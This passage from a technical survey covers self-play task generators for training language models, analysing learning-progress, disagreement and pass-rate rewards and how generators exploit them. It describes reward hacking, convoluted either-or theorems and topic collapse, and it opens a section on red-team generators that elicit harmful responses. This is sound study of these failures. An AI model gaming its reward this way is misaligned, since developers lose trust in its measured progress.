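Raising the score to the power 0.3 then enlarges small values. With eight attempts at each end, the coin's average sampling weight is 0.25, five times the minimum. A task whose true success rate rises from one in eight to five in eight has a weight of 0.78, only about three times the coin's. In Zhou and colleagues' data, problems the model had already mastered similarly received about a fifth of the total sampling weight.

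Chance also hides real progress. A task whose true pass rate rises from one in eight to three in eight shows no gain in 18% of such measurements. In one of the trial runs, 31% of the problems classed as learnable based on full training received the minimum weight, though some of those had hardly improved under full training either.

Measuring groups of similar tasks works much better, and developers can usually form these groups because they know which template or generator produced each task. For 100 coin-flip tasks, the average change is centred on zero with a standard error of 0.025. This works only if the average includes losses as well as gains. If the formula sets each task's loss to zero first, the average stays near 0.10 however many tasks there are.

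### When real changes mislead

Even a perfectly measured change describes only one training run. A model can make no progress on a problem for hundreds of steps and then learn to solve it, as happened with the Manufactoria puzzles, so a short trial would score the problem zero. Progress is therefore stronger evidence that a task can be learned than a lack of progress is that it can't.

A solver can also forget. If its pass rate falls from 80% to 30%, TRAJVAL's score is zero, although the solver has already shown that it can learn the task. Using the absolute change instead would bring the task back into training, but it would also double the coin's average apparent gain to 0.20. Schmidhuber's original reward counts losses as negative, so forgetting something and relearning it adds little or nothing to the total reward. A reward that ignores losses would count the same improvement every time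 the solver relearned it.

A solver can raise its success rate by memorising answers, even wrong ones. If it goes from one success in eight attempts to all eight on Task E by learning the wrong answer in the task's answer key, the task scores 0.77, well above the 0.44 for the algebra problem, where the solver rose to five in eight. Loose tests can also produce false gains, as they did in the *Arctic-SWE* experiment.

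TRAJVAL partly avoids this problem because it trains on 512 problems and scores all 17,398. Any real gain on the 97% it doesn't train on must come from practice on other problems. If a task's answer key records a past coin flip, a solver can only memorise it, so the task should show no true gain outside the trial set. Gains on the 512 trial problems could still come from memorisation, since the model sees each one 20 times.

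Gains from training on other tasks are harder to explain. If the solver learns to finish within the length limit, its pass rate may rise on almost every problem, including many from which it has nothing more to learn. Conversely, its pass rate on a problem that needs an unusual method may not rise in the trial, although direct practice would help.

Testing on new tasks also misses a mistake repeated throughout a collection. If a generator fails to carry digits in every answer key, practice on some tasks raises the pass rate on the others. SOAR guards against this by measuring progress on competition problems whose answers did not come from the generator. The generator would earn no reward for teaching a solver its faulty arithmetic, but this requires a set of problems whose answers are already trusted.

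## Disagreement between solvers

Measuring learning progress requires a training run. A developer who already has several trained solvers can instead give them all the same task and compare their answers. Solvers that have learned everything learnable about a task should agree. This holds even for random tasks, because solvers that have seen enough flips of a fair coin all give heads a probability of one half. Disagreement should therefore indicate that at least one solver has something left to learn about the task.

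### Query by committee

In *Query by committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed using disagreement to choose training examples. Several student models train on the same examples, and the algorithm then requests the correct answer to the question on which they disagree most.

One of their test problems was the high-low game, in which the students look for a hidden threshold, say between 0 and 1. The learner names a number and is told whether the threshold is higher or lower, which narrows the range where it can be. Two students who each guess a threshold from the remaining range disagree only about numbers between their guesses. Suppose the learner draws random numbers, picks two new students for each, and asks about a number only if the two students disagree. Each answer then removes 40% of the remaining range on average. After ten questions, about 0.6% of the original range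 is left, compared with 17% after ten random questions.

*Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that a two-student committee's error falls exponentially if each question yields at least a fixed amount of information.

In the high-low game, the right answer to a question never changes. If answers were random, students who had to commit to one answer could keep disagreeing forever, so they would have to give probabilities to recognise the randomness.

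### Separating noise from disagreement

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, looked for the example that would most reduce a learner's uncertainty about its own parameters. That is hard to calculate directly for a model with many parameters, but they showed that the models' predictions are enough:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each model's prediction + mutual information between answer and model

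The mutual information is how much learning the right answer would tell us, on average, about which model to believe. It is high when the models are confident in different answers. The table gives all three quantities in bits for some invented cases.

| Case | Total entropy | Average within models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task B, the coin flip: every model gives heads one half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
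| One model is certain of 18, another of 16 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One model gives 18 a probability of 0.9 and 16 the rest; another does the reverse | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Task C, the hash puzzle: every model gives 1,024 inputs equal chances | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Total entropy is the same in the first three rows, so it can't distinguish a coin flip from a real disagreement. Houlsby and colleagues point out that learners guided by total entropy alone can keep selecting noisy examples.

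Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and treat each possible bias as a model. The uncertainty about the next flip is 1 bit, of which 0.72 bits are within models and 0.28 bits are between them. The between-model part is the mutual information between the flip and the bias. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it falls to about 0.007 bits.

A score of zero doesn't prove that there is nothing to learn, because a sound problem that no model can begin to solve also scores zero if every model is equally unsure of the answer. A high score doesn't guarantee useful learning either. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that reducing uncertainty about parameters may not improve the predictions that matter. For example, if an answer key records one past coin flip and two models have memorised different answers, the task scores a full bit, but finding out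 which model is right doesn't help with any other task.

Curiosity researchers use a similar measure to keep agents away from the noisy TV. Several networks predict the next image, and the agent's reward is the variance between their predictions. Suppose a pixel of static is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and each network predicts the pixel's average over its own 100 frames. Each network's squared error stays near 0.25, but the variance between their predictions is only 0.0025.

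A language model solver in RLVR gives an answer rather than a probability, and on a coin flip it earns the same average reward for always saying "heads" as for saying it half the time. If one solver always says "heads" and another always says "tails", the formula gives the coin flip a full bit of disagreement, even though their answers reflect habit rather than knowledge.

### One solver voting on its own questions

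Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use repeated attempts by a single solver. The generator and the solver start as copies of one model and train in turn, without any outside answers. The solver attempts each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, which then serves as the answer key. The generator earns

reward = 1 − 2 × | share of attempts that gave the pseudo-label − ½ |

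minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when half the attempts match the pseudo-label. Once the generator has trained, it writes 8,000 questions. The solver trains on those where three to seven of ten attempts match.

Disagreement among a single solver's votes corresponds to the part of the entropy that Houlsby and colleagues subtract. If a solver answers "heads" half the time, a task that asks for the result of a coin flip gives the generator an average reward of 0.75 and passes the filter 89% of the time.

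The method still improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for three rounds. To check the pseudo-labels, Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct.

| Round | Average on mathematics benchmarks | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | |
| 1 | 48.1% | 79% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 69% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% |
| 4 | 46.5% | not reported |

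The questions became harder over these rounds. The solver from the first round agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the first set but only 47% of the third. GPT-4o probably made more mistakes on the harder questions too, so the real fall in pseudo-label accuracy may have been smaller.

A wrong pseudo-label is the harmful version of Task E, the task with a wrong answer key. The pseudo-label is by definition the solver's most common answer, so when it is wrong, training rewards the solver's most common mistake. Falling label accuracy may explain the drop in the fourth round, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Smaller models peaked earlier.

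A solver that gives the same wrong answer every time gets the full reward from majority voting, but would get none if graded against the true answers. This problem doesn't show up in the generator's or solver's own rewards. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares the average majority-vote reward with the reward that true answers would give, and treats a growing gap as a sign of reward hacking.

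### Choosing which pseudo-labels to trust

Huang and colleagues' filter also removes some ambiguous questions, because a very small majority often means the question is unclear. Without the filter, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1% to 47.4%, and the average general reasoning score from 31.2% to 26.7%. But the filter also discards questions on which eight or more attempts match, and these questions usually have the most reliable labels.

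In *Learning What to Practice*, Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026) add a rule that their system, DiagEvo, keeps a question only if the most common answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the second most common. With twelve attempts per question, at most 39% of questions about a fair coin flip would pass. The system also records why the solver fails and has the generator write questions about recurring causes.

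They measured pseudo-label accuracy on 200 questions with human-checked reference answers. Without either remedy, accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, so using GPT-4o as the answer key does not fully explain the decline in *R-Zero*. On the fifth-round questions, accuracy was 72% for a solver trained with the record of failures and 75% for one also trained with the runner-up rule. The difference between these two solvers is only six questions, but the runner-up rule also raised average mathematics accuracy by 1.4 points. Even with both remedies, the solver's mathematics score peaked in round five and then fell slightly.

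In *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a solver on 2,000 easy problems with known answers. The solver then labels harder problems. If all its attempts agree, the method accepts the answer. If they differ slightly, the solver reviews its answers and chooses one. If they vary widely, the method defers the problem to a later round. It would usually keep deferring a problem whose answer depended on a coin flip. After three rounds, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 35.7% for supervised GRPO.

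A question that the solver always answers the same way has a more reliable label but produces no update in GRPO. Most of the training signal therefore comes from questions with split votes, whose labels are the least reliable.

### A reward for disagreement between three solvers

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) argue that one solver's consistency isn't enough to tell whether a question is easy or just happens to suit that solver's biases. They therefore add a reward for disagreement between three solvers. Two are the same trained Qwen3-4B model, sampled at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0 (a higher temperature makes answers more varied). The third is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 0.7.

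Each solver answers a question ten times, and the system takes its most common answer. The disagreement reward is the entropy of these three answers divided by log 3. It is 0 if all three agree, 0.58 if two agree, and 1 if all differ. The generator's full reward is

reward = min(s, 1 − s) + ½ × disagreement reward − repetition penalty

Here s is the share of all 30 attempts that gave the most common answer overall. The first term is half of Huang and colleagues' reward, calculated from the pooled attempts.

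A solver trained on the resulting questions was compared with one trained by ordinary *R-Zero* for one round.

| Benchmark | *R-Zero* | With disagreement reward |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 59.20% | 60.40% |
| AMC | 44.38% | 45.70% |
| Olympiad | 29.48% | 30.96% |
| GSM8K | 89.99% | 89.39% |

The average gain on the three competition benchmarks was 1.34 points, and the loss on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, was 0.60 points. These differences are small, and the study reports no repeated runs. The new method also included an extra round of generator training, and a second round with the old reward would have shown how much of the gain came from that.

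During this one round, the average disagreement reward rose from 0.61 to 0.72. Selvendran and Zhang did not test whether the method avoids the later decline seen in *R-Zero*.

### What the most common answer hides

Keeping only each solver's most common answer discards the information needed to recognise noise. If each solver answers "heads" half the time on Task B, its most common answer is equally likely to be heads or tails. The three solvers' most common answers then all match a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the average disagreement reward is 0.75 × 0.58, or about 0.43.

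The next table compares this reward with the mutual information, ignoring the repetition penalty.

| Case | Disagreement reward | Full reward | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solvers always agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Two solvers always say 18, one always says 16 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.92 bits |
| Hash puzzle, with 30 different guesses | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |

The generator earns slightly more on average for a coin flip than for a question that divides three confident solvers.

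A developer could get a better score from the same 30 answers by subtracting the average entropy of the individual solvers' answers from the entropy of the pooled answers. The result is about 0.92 bits for the confident split and 0.05 bits for the coin flip, where the small remainder is due to chance. This correction fails on the hash puzzle, where no guess repeats. Ten attempts per solver are too few to show that the solvers are guessing from the same distribution, so the estimate is 1.58 bits, the maximum for three solvers. The developer would have to exclude questions on which individual solvers rarely repeat an answer.

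### Agreement on errors and disagreement without learning

If every solver gets a question wrong in the same way, there is no disagreement, so the question looks mastered even though the solvers need to practise it. Adding solvers helps only if some of them don't make that mistake. Two of Selvendran and Zhang's solvers have the same weights, so they share every consistent mistake and can differ only on questions where the underlying model is uncertain.

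Ambiguous questions, by contrast, can produce disagreement with high mutual information, because solvers that read a question differently can each be confident in their answers, as on Jiang and colleagues' diet problem. Training on the majority's answer may remove this disagreement by teaching all the solvers one reading, without making any of them better at mathematics.

Weak solvers can also disagree because none of them can begin to solve the question. If three solvers guess among ten equally likely answers, their most common answers all differ 72% of the time and exactly two match 27% of the time, for an average disagreement reward of 0.88. A generator could therefore earn more by writing a question that no solver can work out than by finding one that a single solver can.

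### Requiring a second solver to succeed

A developer can avoid rewarding shared confusion by counting a task only if a stronger or better-informed solver succeeds where the solver in training fails. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a version of this called PAIRED. A generator builds mazes for two solvers and earns

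reward = second solver's score − trained solver's score

The second solver trains to maximize this gap, and the first trains to minimize it. The gap is an estimate of regret that uses the second solver in place of the best possible one. It is zero for a maze with no route to the goal, so the generator gets no reward for making one. Unlike exact regret, the gap is also zero for the hash puzzle, because neither solver can find the input.

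Dennis and colleagues proved that the trained solver minimises its largest regret if the three models reach an equilibrium in which the generator and the second solver jointly do as well as possible. Training may not reach such an equilibrium. When the score includes a bonus for speed, the generator's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the trained solver fails and the second solver passes. As the trained solver improves, the generator has to build harder mazes.

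On two mazes designed by people, Labyrinth and Maze, PAIRED's solvers succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts, respectively. Solvers trained against a generator rewarded only for their failures succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random mazes failed every attempt at both.

PAIRED estimates the gap by comparing the second solver's best attempt with the trained solver's average. This makes sense in a maze, where one success proves that a route exists. On a coin flip, the best of eight guesses is almost always right, so the gap would be nearly 0.5 even if neither solver could predict the flip. Comparing averages instead would make the expected gap zero.

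*AR²* (2025) checks the task instead of using a second solver. Its generator rewrites existing problems and earns a reward for the student's failure only after the system confirms that the new version is computationally equivalent to the original. If the original has a solution, so does the new version, but the student may still be unable to learn it.

### Strong and weak language models

*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tasks that a language model writes from documents. The strong solver is a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the weak solver, which will train on the tasks, is a 4-billion-parameter one. In the first experiment, the tasks are questions about computer science papers. A judging model scores each answer between 0 and 1 using criteria that the generator wrote.

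The system accepts a question if the strong solver averages at least 0.65, the weak solver averages below 0.5, and the gap between them is at least 0.20. Otherwise the generator receives feedback and writes another question. With ordinary prompting, the average gap was only 0.02, because both solvers did well. Accepted questions had an average gap of 0.31 and took an average of 6.6 rounds to produce. Of the failed rounds in a sample, 80% produced a question that was too easy for the weak solver, and 13% produced one that the strong solver couldn't answer reliably.

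The weak solver learned more from these questions than from the same number of ordinary ones. On a test set of similar questions, its average score rose from 0.37 to 0.63, compared with 0.50 after training on ordinary questions. It also scored higher on a test set of ordinary questions, at 0.77 compared to 0.73.

A large gap did not guarantee a good question. Of the about 2,800 questions the system accepted, only 1,300 passed a final check for problems such as leaked details and malformed criteria.

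Repeated tries also make it more likely that a random task will be accepted by chance. Suppose tasks were graded pass or fail, with three attempts per solver as in this experiment. A task decided by a coin flip would meet the thresholds one time in four, when the strong solver passed at least two attempts and the weak solver at most one. A generator that proposed such tasks for six rounds would get one accepted 82% of the time. Fresh attempts at each accepted task would remove most of these random tasks.

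### Why a wider gap can teach less

In Kulikov and colleagues' second experiment, which used legal documents, ordinary prompting already produced a gap of 0.56 between the solvers, and the fixed thresholds would have accepted most of the questions. But the weak solver averaged only 0.16, and on many questions four or five of its five attempts scored zero, which leaves GRPO little to learn from.

They replaced the thresholds with a judging model that looked at how the weak solver's scores varied and decided whether the question suited GRPO. The average gap narrowed to 0.42, while the weak solver's average score rose to 0.28 and its scores varied more between attempts.

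| Model | Score on PRBench-Legal |
|---|---|
| 4B model before training | 0.280 |
| 4B model trained on ordinary questions | 0.377 |
| 4B model trained on selected questions | 0.441 |
| 397B model without this training | 0.404 |

The questions with the narrower gap trained the solver better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gap. The selected questions were also much shorter, which made them more like those in the benchmark, and the judging model had statistics on how the two solvers performed on that benchmark.

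Requiring the strong solver to succeed also removes Task E if that solver answers 18, because the key lists 16. But the weak solver may still be unable to learn a task that the strong one can do, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

The second solver can be given more information than the first. In DARC, the teacher can read the source document when it labels a question. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 56.3% on nine benchmarks with DARC and 53.8% with *R-Zero*. DARC also uses documents and difficulty targets to write its questions, so the better-informed teacher may explain only part of the difference.

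On Task D, the baker's problem, a teacher that had read the missing fact would succeed while the solver kept failing, and this gap would make an unanswerable question look learnable. If the teacher also tried the question without the document, its results would help show whether the gap came from missing information or a lack of skill.

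## What generators produce when rewarded for learnable tasks

A filter based on pass rate, learning progress or solver disagreement selects from existing tasks. Many systems also reward the generator with the same signal, so it learns to write more tasks that score well. If a few worthless tasks score highly, training can lead the generator to produce mostly tasks like them.

### How training magnifies a small error

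Suppose a generator writes one coin flip like Task B for every 999 algebra problems like Task A. A developer scores each task by 4p(1 − p), the usual pass-rate score rescaled to a maximum of 1. The coin flip scores 1 and each algebra problem scores 0.44. If the developer keeps the 100 highest-scoring tasks out of 1,000, only one of them is a coin flip, which does little harm.

Now suppose the developer trains the generator on this score. Such training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, use a standard formula for the best possible generator under that penalty:

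new probability of a task ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. Coin flips make up 0.3% of the output with β = 0.5, 22% with β = 0.1 and 99% with β = 0.05. The score is wrong about the coin flip in the same way throughout, but a filter can only select from what the generator already writes, while training changes what it writes.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, followed this problem through an unusually long training run. Their solver had to prove 3,323 target theorems in Lean. Models had translated these from ordinary mathematics problems, so some were probably false. The researchers removed any theorem that a prover could disprove. They also removed the third of a remaining sample of 5,000 that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable.

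Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write Lean proofs:

- The solver makes eight attempts at every target theorem in each round, and eight at every generated one.
- The generator, which the paper calls the Conjecturer, receives a target that the solver has never proved. It writes a simpler theorem that should help with the proof.
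- The Guide is a judge that compares each generated theorem with its target. It stays fixed during the run.

The generator's reward is a product:

reward = pass-rate reward × Guide score

The pass-rate reward is 1 minus the solver's pass rate. It is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the round. The Guide score adds up to 5 points for relevance to the target, up to 2 for a simple conclusion and 1 for having no redundant assumptions. A very complicated conclusion reduces the whole score to zero. The two parts are multiplied together, so the generator can't make up for a pointless theorem by making it hard.

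Bailey and colleagues wrote this rubric by hand. They ran a long trial, read the generated theorems, noted their flaws and told the Guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The rubric therefore covers the flaws they had already seen, and a new subject would need its own trial.

The main run produced over 6 billion tokens. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of targets proved so far to project where each method would level off. The projected share was 7% higher for Self-Guided Self-Play than for their best version of plain reinforcement learning, which trained only on the targets. After 200 rounds and about 1,600 attempts at each target, the 7-billion-parameter model had proved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. Because the number of attempts differed so much, this comparison is better evidence of the value of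 a long run than of the two models' skill.

### Either-or theorems

When the researchers removed the Guide, the generator's theorems degenerated. Over 80% ended up with either-or conclusions, compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. For one target about the side lengths of a triangle, the generator with the Guide wrote a related theorem that assumed an order for the lengths, which is a useful first step, while the generator without it wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

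An invented example of this type is the theorem that if a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, then a + b > c, or a² + b² = 7c, or abc < 5, and so on through eight alternatives. The first alternative is always true and easy to prove, and proving it proves the theorem. A solver that picks an alternative at random succeeds once in eight attempts. The generator then earns a pass-rate reward of 7/8, the highest possible, for a theorem that is hard only because the solver has to guess which alternative to prove.

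Lean checked every proof, so none of these rewards came from a wrong answer key. The generator without the Guide produced far more theorems that the solver could train on, but this did not help the solver prove more targets. The collapse became clear only after about four million attempted proofs, so a shorter experiment could have missed it.

### How much the judge contributes

The fall in either-or theorems is weak evidence for the Guide, because its rubric penalises complicated either-or conclusions directly. The share of targets proved is a better test.

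| Version | Projected share of targets proved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.1% |
| Without the Guide | 65.5% |
| Without the Guide, generator not trained | lower, but above plain reinforcement learning |
| Without the Guide, generator not shown the targets | no better than plain reinforcement learning |

The Guide adds only 1.6 points. When the curve was refit to random halves of the main run's data, its projection varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. If the curve without the Guide is equally uncertain, the difference is about one standard error, though the full method was also ahead at every point during training. Most of the gain over plain reinforcement learning comes from showing the generator an unsolved target.

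The solver's training method also matters. Under CISPO, a relative of GRPO, the solver soon gave nearly the same proof on every attempt at a theorem, so pass rates clustered at 0 and 1. The generator gets no reward at either extreme, so it stopped learning, and the solver did no better than it had without generated theorems.

### A theory of varied theorems

Earlier theorem-proving systems also drifted towards needlessly complicated statements. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) analyses the problem by treating theorems as points in a graph. A line joins two theorems if every prover in a given class has a similar success rate on both. In each round, the solver trains on theorems with known proofs, and the generator moves from each one to a random neighbour. The solver can usually prove the neighbour too, which gives it a new theorem to train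 on.

How fast this process spreads depends on the graph. Suppose that for any finite set of theorems, at least a fraction 1/κ of the line-ends in the set belong to lines that lead out of it. If training fails on at most a fraction ε of the theorems it covers, the guaranteed number of provable theorems grows in each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))²

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, this is 1.18, or at least a 3,700-fold increase over 50 rounds. With κ = 2 and ε above 0.125, the guarantee does not imply any growth.

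A large number of theorems can still be worth little, because endless variations on one arithmetic exercise all count. Chen and Li therefore measure diversity by taking a few random steps from the training theorems and checking how widely the endpoints spread:

diversity = 1 / Σₓ (qₓ² / πₓ)

Here qₓ is the probability of ending at theorem x, and πₓ is the share of time that an endless walk spends there. Suppose the graph consists of ten equal clusters with very few links between them. The diversity is about 0.1 if all the training theorems come from one cluster, 0.5 if they come equally from five, and 1 if they come equally from all ten. Higher diversity guarantees that more theorems lie within a few steps of one the solver can prove. Chen and Li propose a generator that favours neighbours leading to new clusters, and they prove that it spreads faster in one special family of clustered graphs.

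One of their examples shows that the growth guarantee depends on how the theorems are linked. Each theorem states that some power of a number g equals a given number h in a finite cyclic group, and the proof is the exponent. For large groups, finding the exponent is a standard hard problem in cryptography, much like the hash puzzle in Task C. Multiplying h by g raises the exponent by one, so a solver that can prove one theorem can prove its neighbour. But these theorems form a ring, and any unbroken stretch of it has only two links leading out, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A generator taking single steps would never get far around a ring of cryptographic size.

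Applying the theory requires knowing which theorems are neighbours for every prover in the class, and nobody knows this for real mathematics. Chen and Li suggest learning the similarities with a neural network. The network's output would then be another signal whose errors a generator could exploit.

### Predicting useful tasks from a model's activations

To avoid running a slow solver on every new task, Wolf and colleagues developed PROPEL, which trains a generator in four steps:

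1. The original generator writes a collection of tasks, and the solver attempts each one several times.
2. A frozen copy of the original generator reads each task. The researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the copy's internal activations whether the solver's pass rate falls in the useful band.
3. During training, the frozen copy reads each new task and the probe's score becomes the generator's reward. Invalid tasks get a fixed penalty.
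4. The solver attempts a sample of tasks from the trained generator, to check that they really are useful.

Because the copy is frozen, the generator can raise its reward only by changing the tasks it writes. The probes were not very accurate, with balanced accuracy between 59% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The share of useful tasks still roughly doubled, from 10.1% to 20.0%, for a 3-billion-parameter solver on coding tasks. Part of the gain came from a rise in the share of valid tasks, from 67% to 91%. Among valid tasks, the useful share rose from about 15% to 22%.

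Rewarding the generator with real solver results worked less well than using the probe. It raised the useful share to only 14.0% and took about 54,000 rollouts, compared with about 23,000 to train the probe. The probe may have worked better because it gives every valid task a graded score, whereas eight rollouts give only a noisy yes or no on whether a task is in the band.

For software repair, the generator planted bugs in real programs, and a 27-billion-parameter solver had up to three attempts to fix each one. On programs that neither the probe nor the generator had trained on, the useful share rose from 9.8% (6 of 61 bugs) before training to 19.6% (29 of 148) after it. With so few bugs and only one training run, chance could explain much of the difference. The rest of the distribution changed more than the useful share did.

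| Solver's result on the planted bugs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed every time | 72.1% | 19.6% |
| Fixed sometimes | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Never fixed | 18.0% | 60.8% |

The probe mainly taught the generator to avoid easy bugs. Most of the new ones were too hard for this solver.

### Collapse onto one topic

The coding generator also lost much of its variety. After training, 74% of its tasks for the smaller solver were about sorting, whereas the original generator's most common topic made up 32%. In one task that Wolf and colleagues present as a success, a function sorts a list, computes running totals and returns the last one. The result is the sum of the list, so the sorting changes nothing and the task, like the either-or theorems, is more complicated than it needs to be. The solver got it right in two of eight attempts, which puts it in the useful band.

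The researchers tried two remedies. The first trains two probes and rewards the generator with the lower score, so a task must satisfy both. The second trains an auxiliary probe to reject valid tasks that the first probe had wrongly scored as useful, along with tasks from the overused topic.

| Generator's reward | Useful tasks | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 10.1% | 32% |
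| One probe | 20.0% | 74% |
| Lower score of two probes | 17.3% | 69% |
| Auxiliary probe alone | 1.8% | nearly 100% |
| Lower score of the original and auxiliary probes | 15.3% | 32% |

The auxiliary probe failed badly as the only reward. The generator switched from sorting to very easy text manipulation, and 99.7% of its tasks were valid but only 1.8% were useful. Combining the auxiliary probe with the original one restored the original variety and kept about half of the gain in useful tasks. That result comes from a single run, while the figures for one probe and for two probes are averages of three runs.

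For the smaller solver, using two probes barely reduced the concentration, by much less than the variation between runs. For a 7-billion-parameter solver, it reduced the most common topic's share from 67% to 54%, but the useful share also fell, from 12.6% to 9.8%. Two probes trained on the same data probably share many errors, and using the lower score does not correct those.

### Other defences

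The most basic defence is to keep invalid tasks out of training. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested this on *Absolute Zero*'s output-prediction tasks by switching the execution filter on and off. With the filter, the solver's accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71%, even when its reward depended only on agreement among its own answers. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards, including those that used the true output. The generator had filled the training pool with programs whose output depended on things like the order in which Python lists a set.

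Pu and colleagues repeated the test in a small invented language in which every program has exactly one output. Without the filter, a solver rewarded for correct answers stayed near its starting accuracy, but one rewarded for agreeing with itself still collapsed. They conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability. However, a validity filter prevents false rewards without making the tasks worth solving, and Bailey and colleagues' generator degenerated even though Lean checked every proof.

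A filter that lets through some invalid programs can do damage before test scores fall. When Pu and colleagues admitted 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap between the solver's self-agreement and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on the training task collapsed only when they admitted 40%, and scores on a broader set of tests stayed near their starting level even longer.

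Anchoring a generator to target problems encourages copying, since the easiest way to write a relevant task is to copy the target. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards a task if training on its solution would change the solver's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on a reference solution. This comparison estimates the benefit that SOAR measures by training copies of the solver. On Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 theorems, the reference was the proof of a theorem that the generator had just read. By round 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were near-copies of the theorem the generator had read. Multiplying the reward by 1 minus the share of words the two theorems had in common suppressed the copying. With this correction, the method matched the results of a pass-rate reward in 40% fewer GPU-hours, in one run of each.

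The coding experiment in *CompassPlay* used 32 reference problems that the generator never saw, so it could not copy them. Over three runs, average coding accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher than with a pass-rate reward. Bailey and colleagues had discouraged copying in a different way, by giving no relevance points to a theorem that only renames the target's variables.

Other systems combine several such rules. *D²Evo* (2026) shows the generator real problems of medium difficulty, and *Skill Self-Play* (2026) withholds the reward from badly formed tasks. *G-Zero* (2026), whose generator also writes hints, penalises long hints and repetition. Wei and colleagues explain that *R-Zero*'s repetition penalty compares questions using BLEU, a score based on shared sequences of words. Such a penalty can miss a narrowing in the range of topics. In the PROPEL experiment with the 7-billion-parameter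 solver, a BLEU-based measure of repetition rose only from 0.72 to 0.73, while the most common topic grew from 29% to 67% of the tasks.

### Reweighting a fixed generator

Deng and colleagues keep the generator frozen. In each round, it writes 2,000 questions and then proposes a changed version of each one, up to five times. The method always accepts a change that brings the solver's agreement with itself closer to one half, and sometimes accepts one that doesn't. It targets the same reweighted distribution that training would, but only approximates it, because it uses noisy scores and leaves out a correction that is too hard to calculate. Deng and colleagues don't claim that a longer search would fix this.

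After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter solver averaged 47.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.9% for *R-Zero* and 45.7% when it trained on the frozen model's unaltered questions. The method took about half as long as *R-Zero*. The share of questions in the target band rose from 50.7% to 69.0%, but the researchers measured this with the same answers they had used to choose the questions, so the true rise is probably smaller.

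Freezing the generator doesn't correct the reward. A coin flip still scores higher than a sound problem that the solver usually gets right, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain answers may come from ambiguous or ill-posed questions. Any protection comes from keeping the search short and starting with fresh questions each round. Freezing also has a drawback in longer runs. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, the solver mastered most of what an untrained generator could write, and the supply of useful theorems shrank.

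The table compares the evidence for each defence.

| Defence | Controlled evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validity filter | Strong: training collapses without it | Valid but pointless tasks |
| Anchoring to unsolved targets | Good: the gain over plain reinforcement learning disappears without it | Copies of the target |
| Quality judge | Weak: 1.6 points in a projection | Flaws not in its rubric |
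| Penalty for copying | Limited: one run of each version | The same idea in other words |
| Two probes | Mixed: a clear effect for one of two solvers | Errors that both probes share |
| Refreshed probe | Limited: one run | The next error the generator finds |
| Graph-based diversity measure | None: proofs only | Errors in the map of neighbours |
| Reweighting a fixed generator | Some for accuracy, none for preventing collapse | Any flawed task that the reward favours |

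Most of these comparisons are limited because the experiments were short. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds, and Wolf and colleagues trained their generators for at most 50 steps. Bailey and colleagues' generator without a judge seemed to work well for much longer than that before it degenerated.

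## Red-team generators and tasks graded by a judge

A red-team generator writes inputs meant to make the solver, here called the target, misbehave, and it earns a reward when the target does. Developers use these generators to find harmful or rule-breaking responses before the public does, then train the target to stop giving them. No program can compute whether a response is harmful, so a second model usually acts as the judge. The generator earns the same reward for a real failure as for a harmless response that the judge wrongly flags.

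### The red-teaming loop

The generator writes a request, the target responds, and the judge scores how bad the response is. The generator trains on that score by reinforcement learning.

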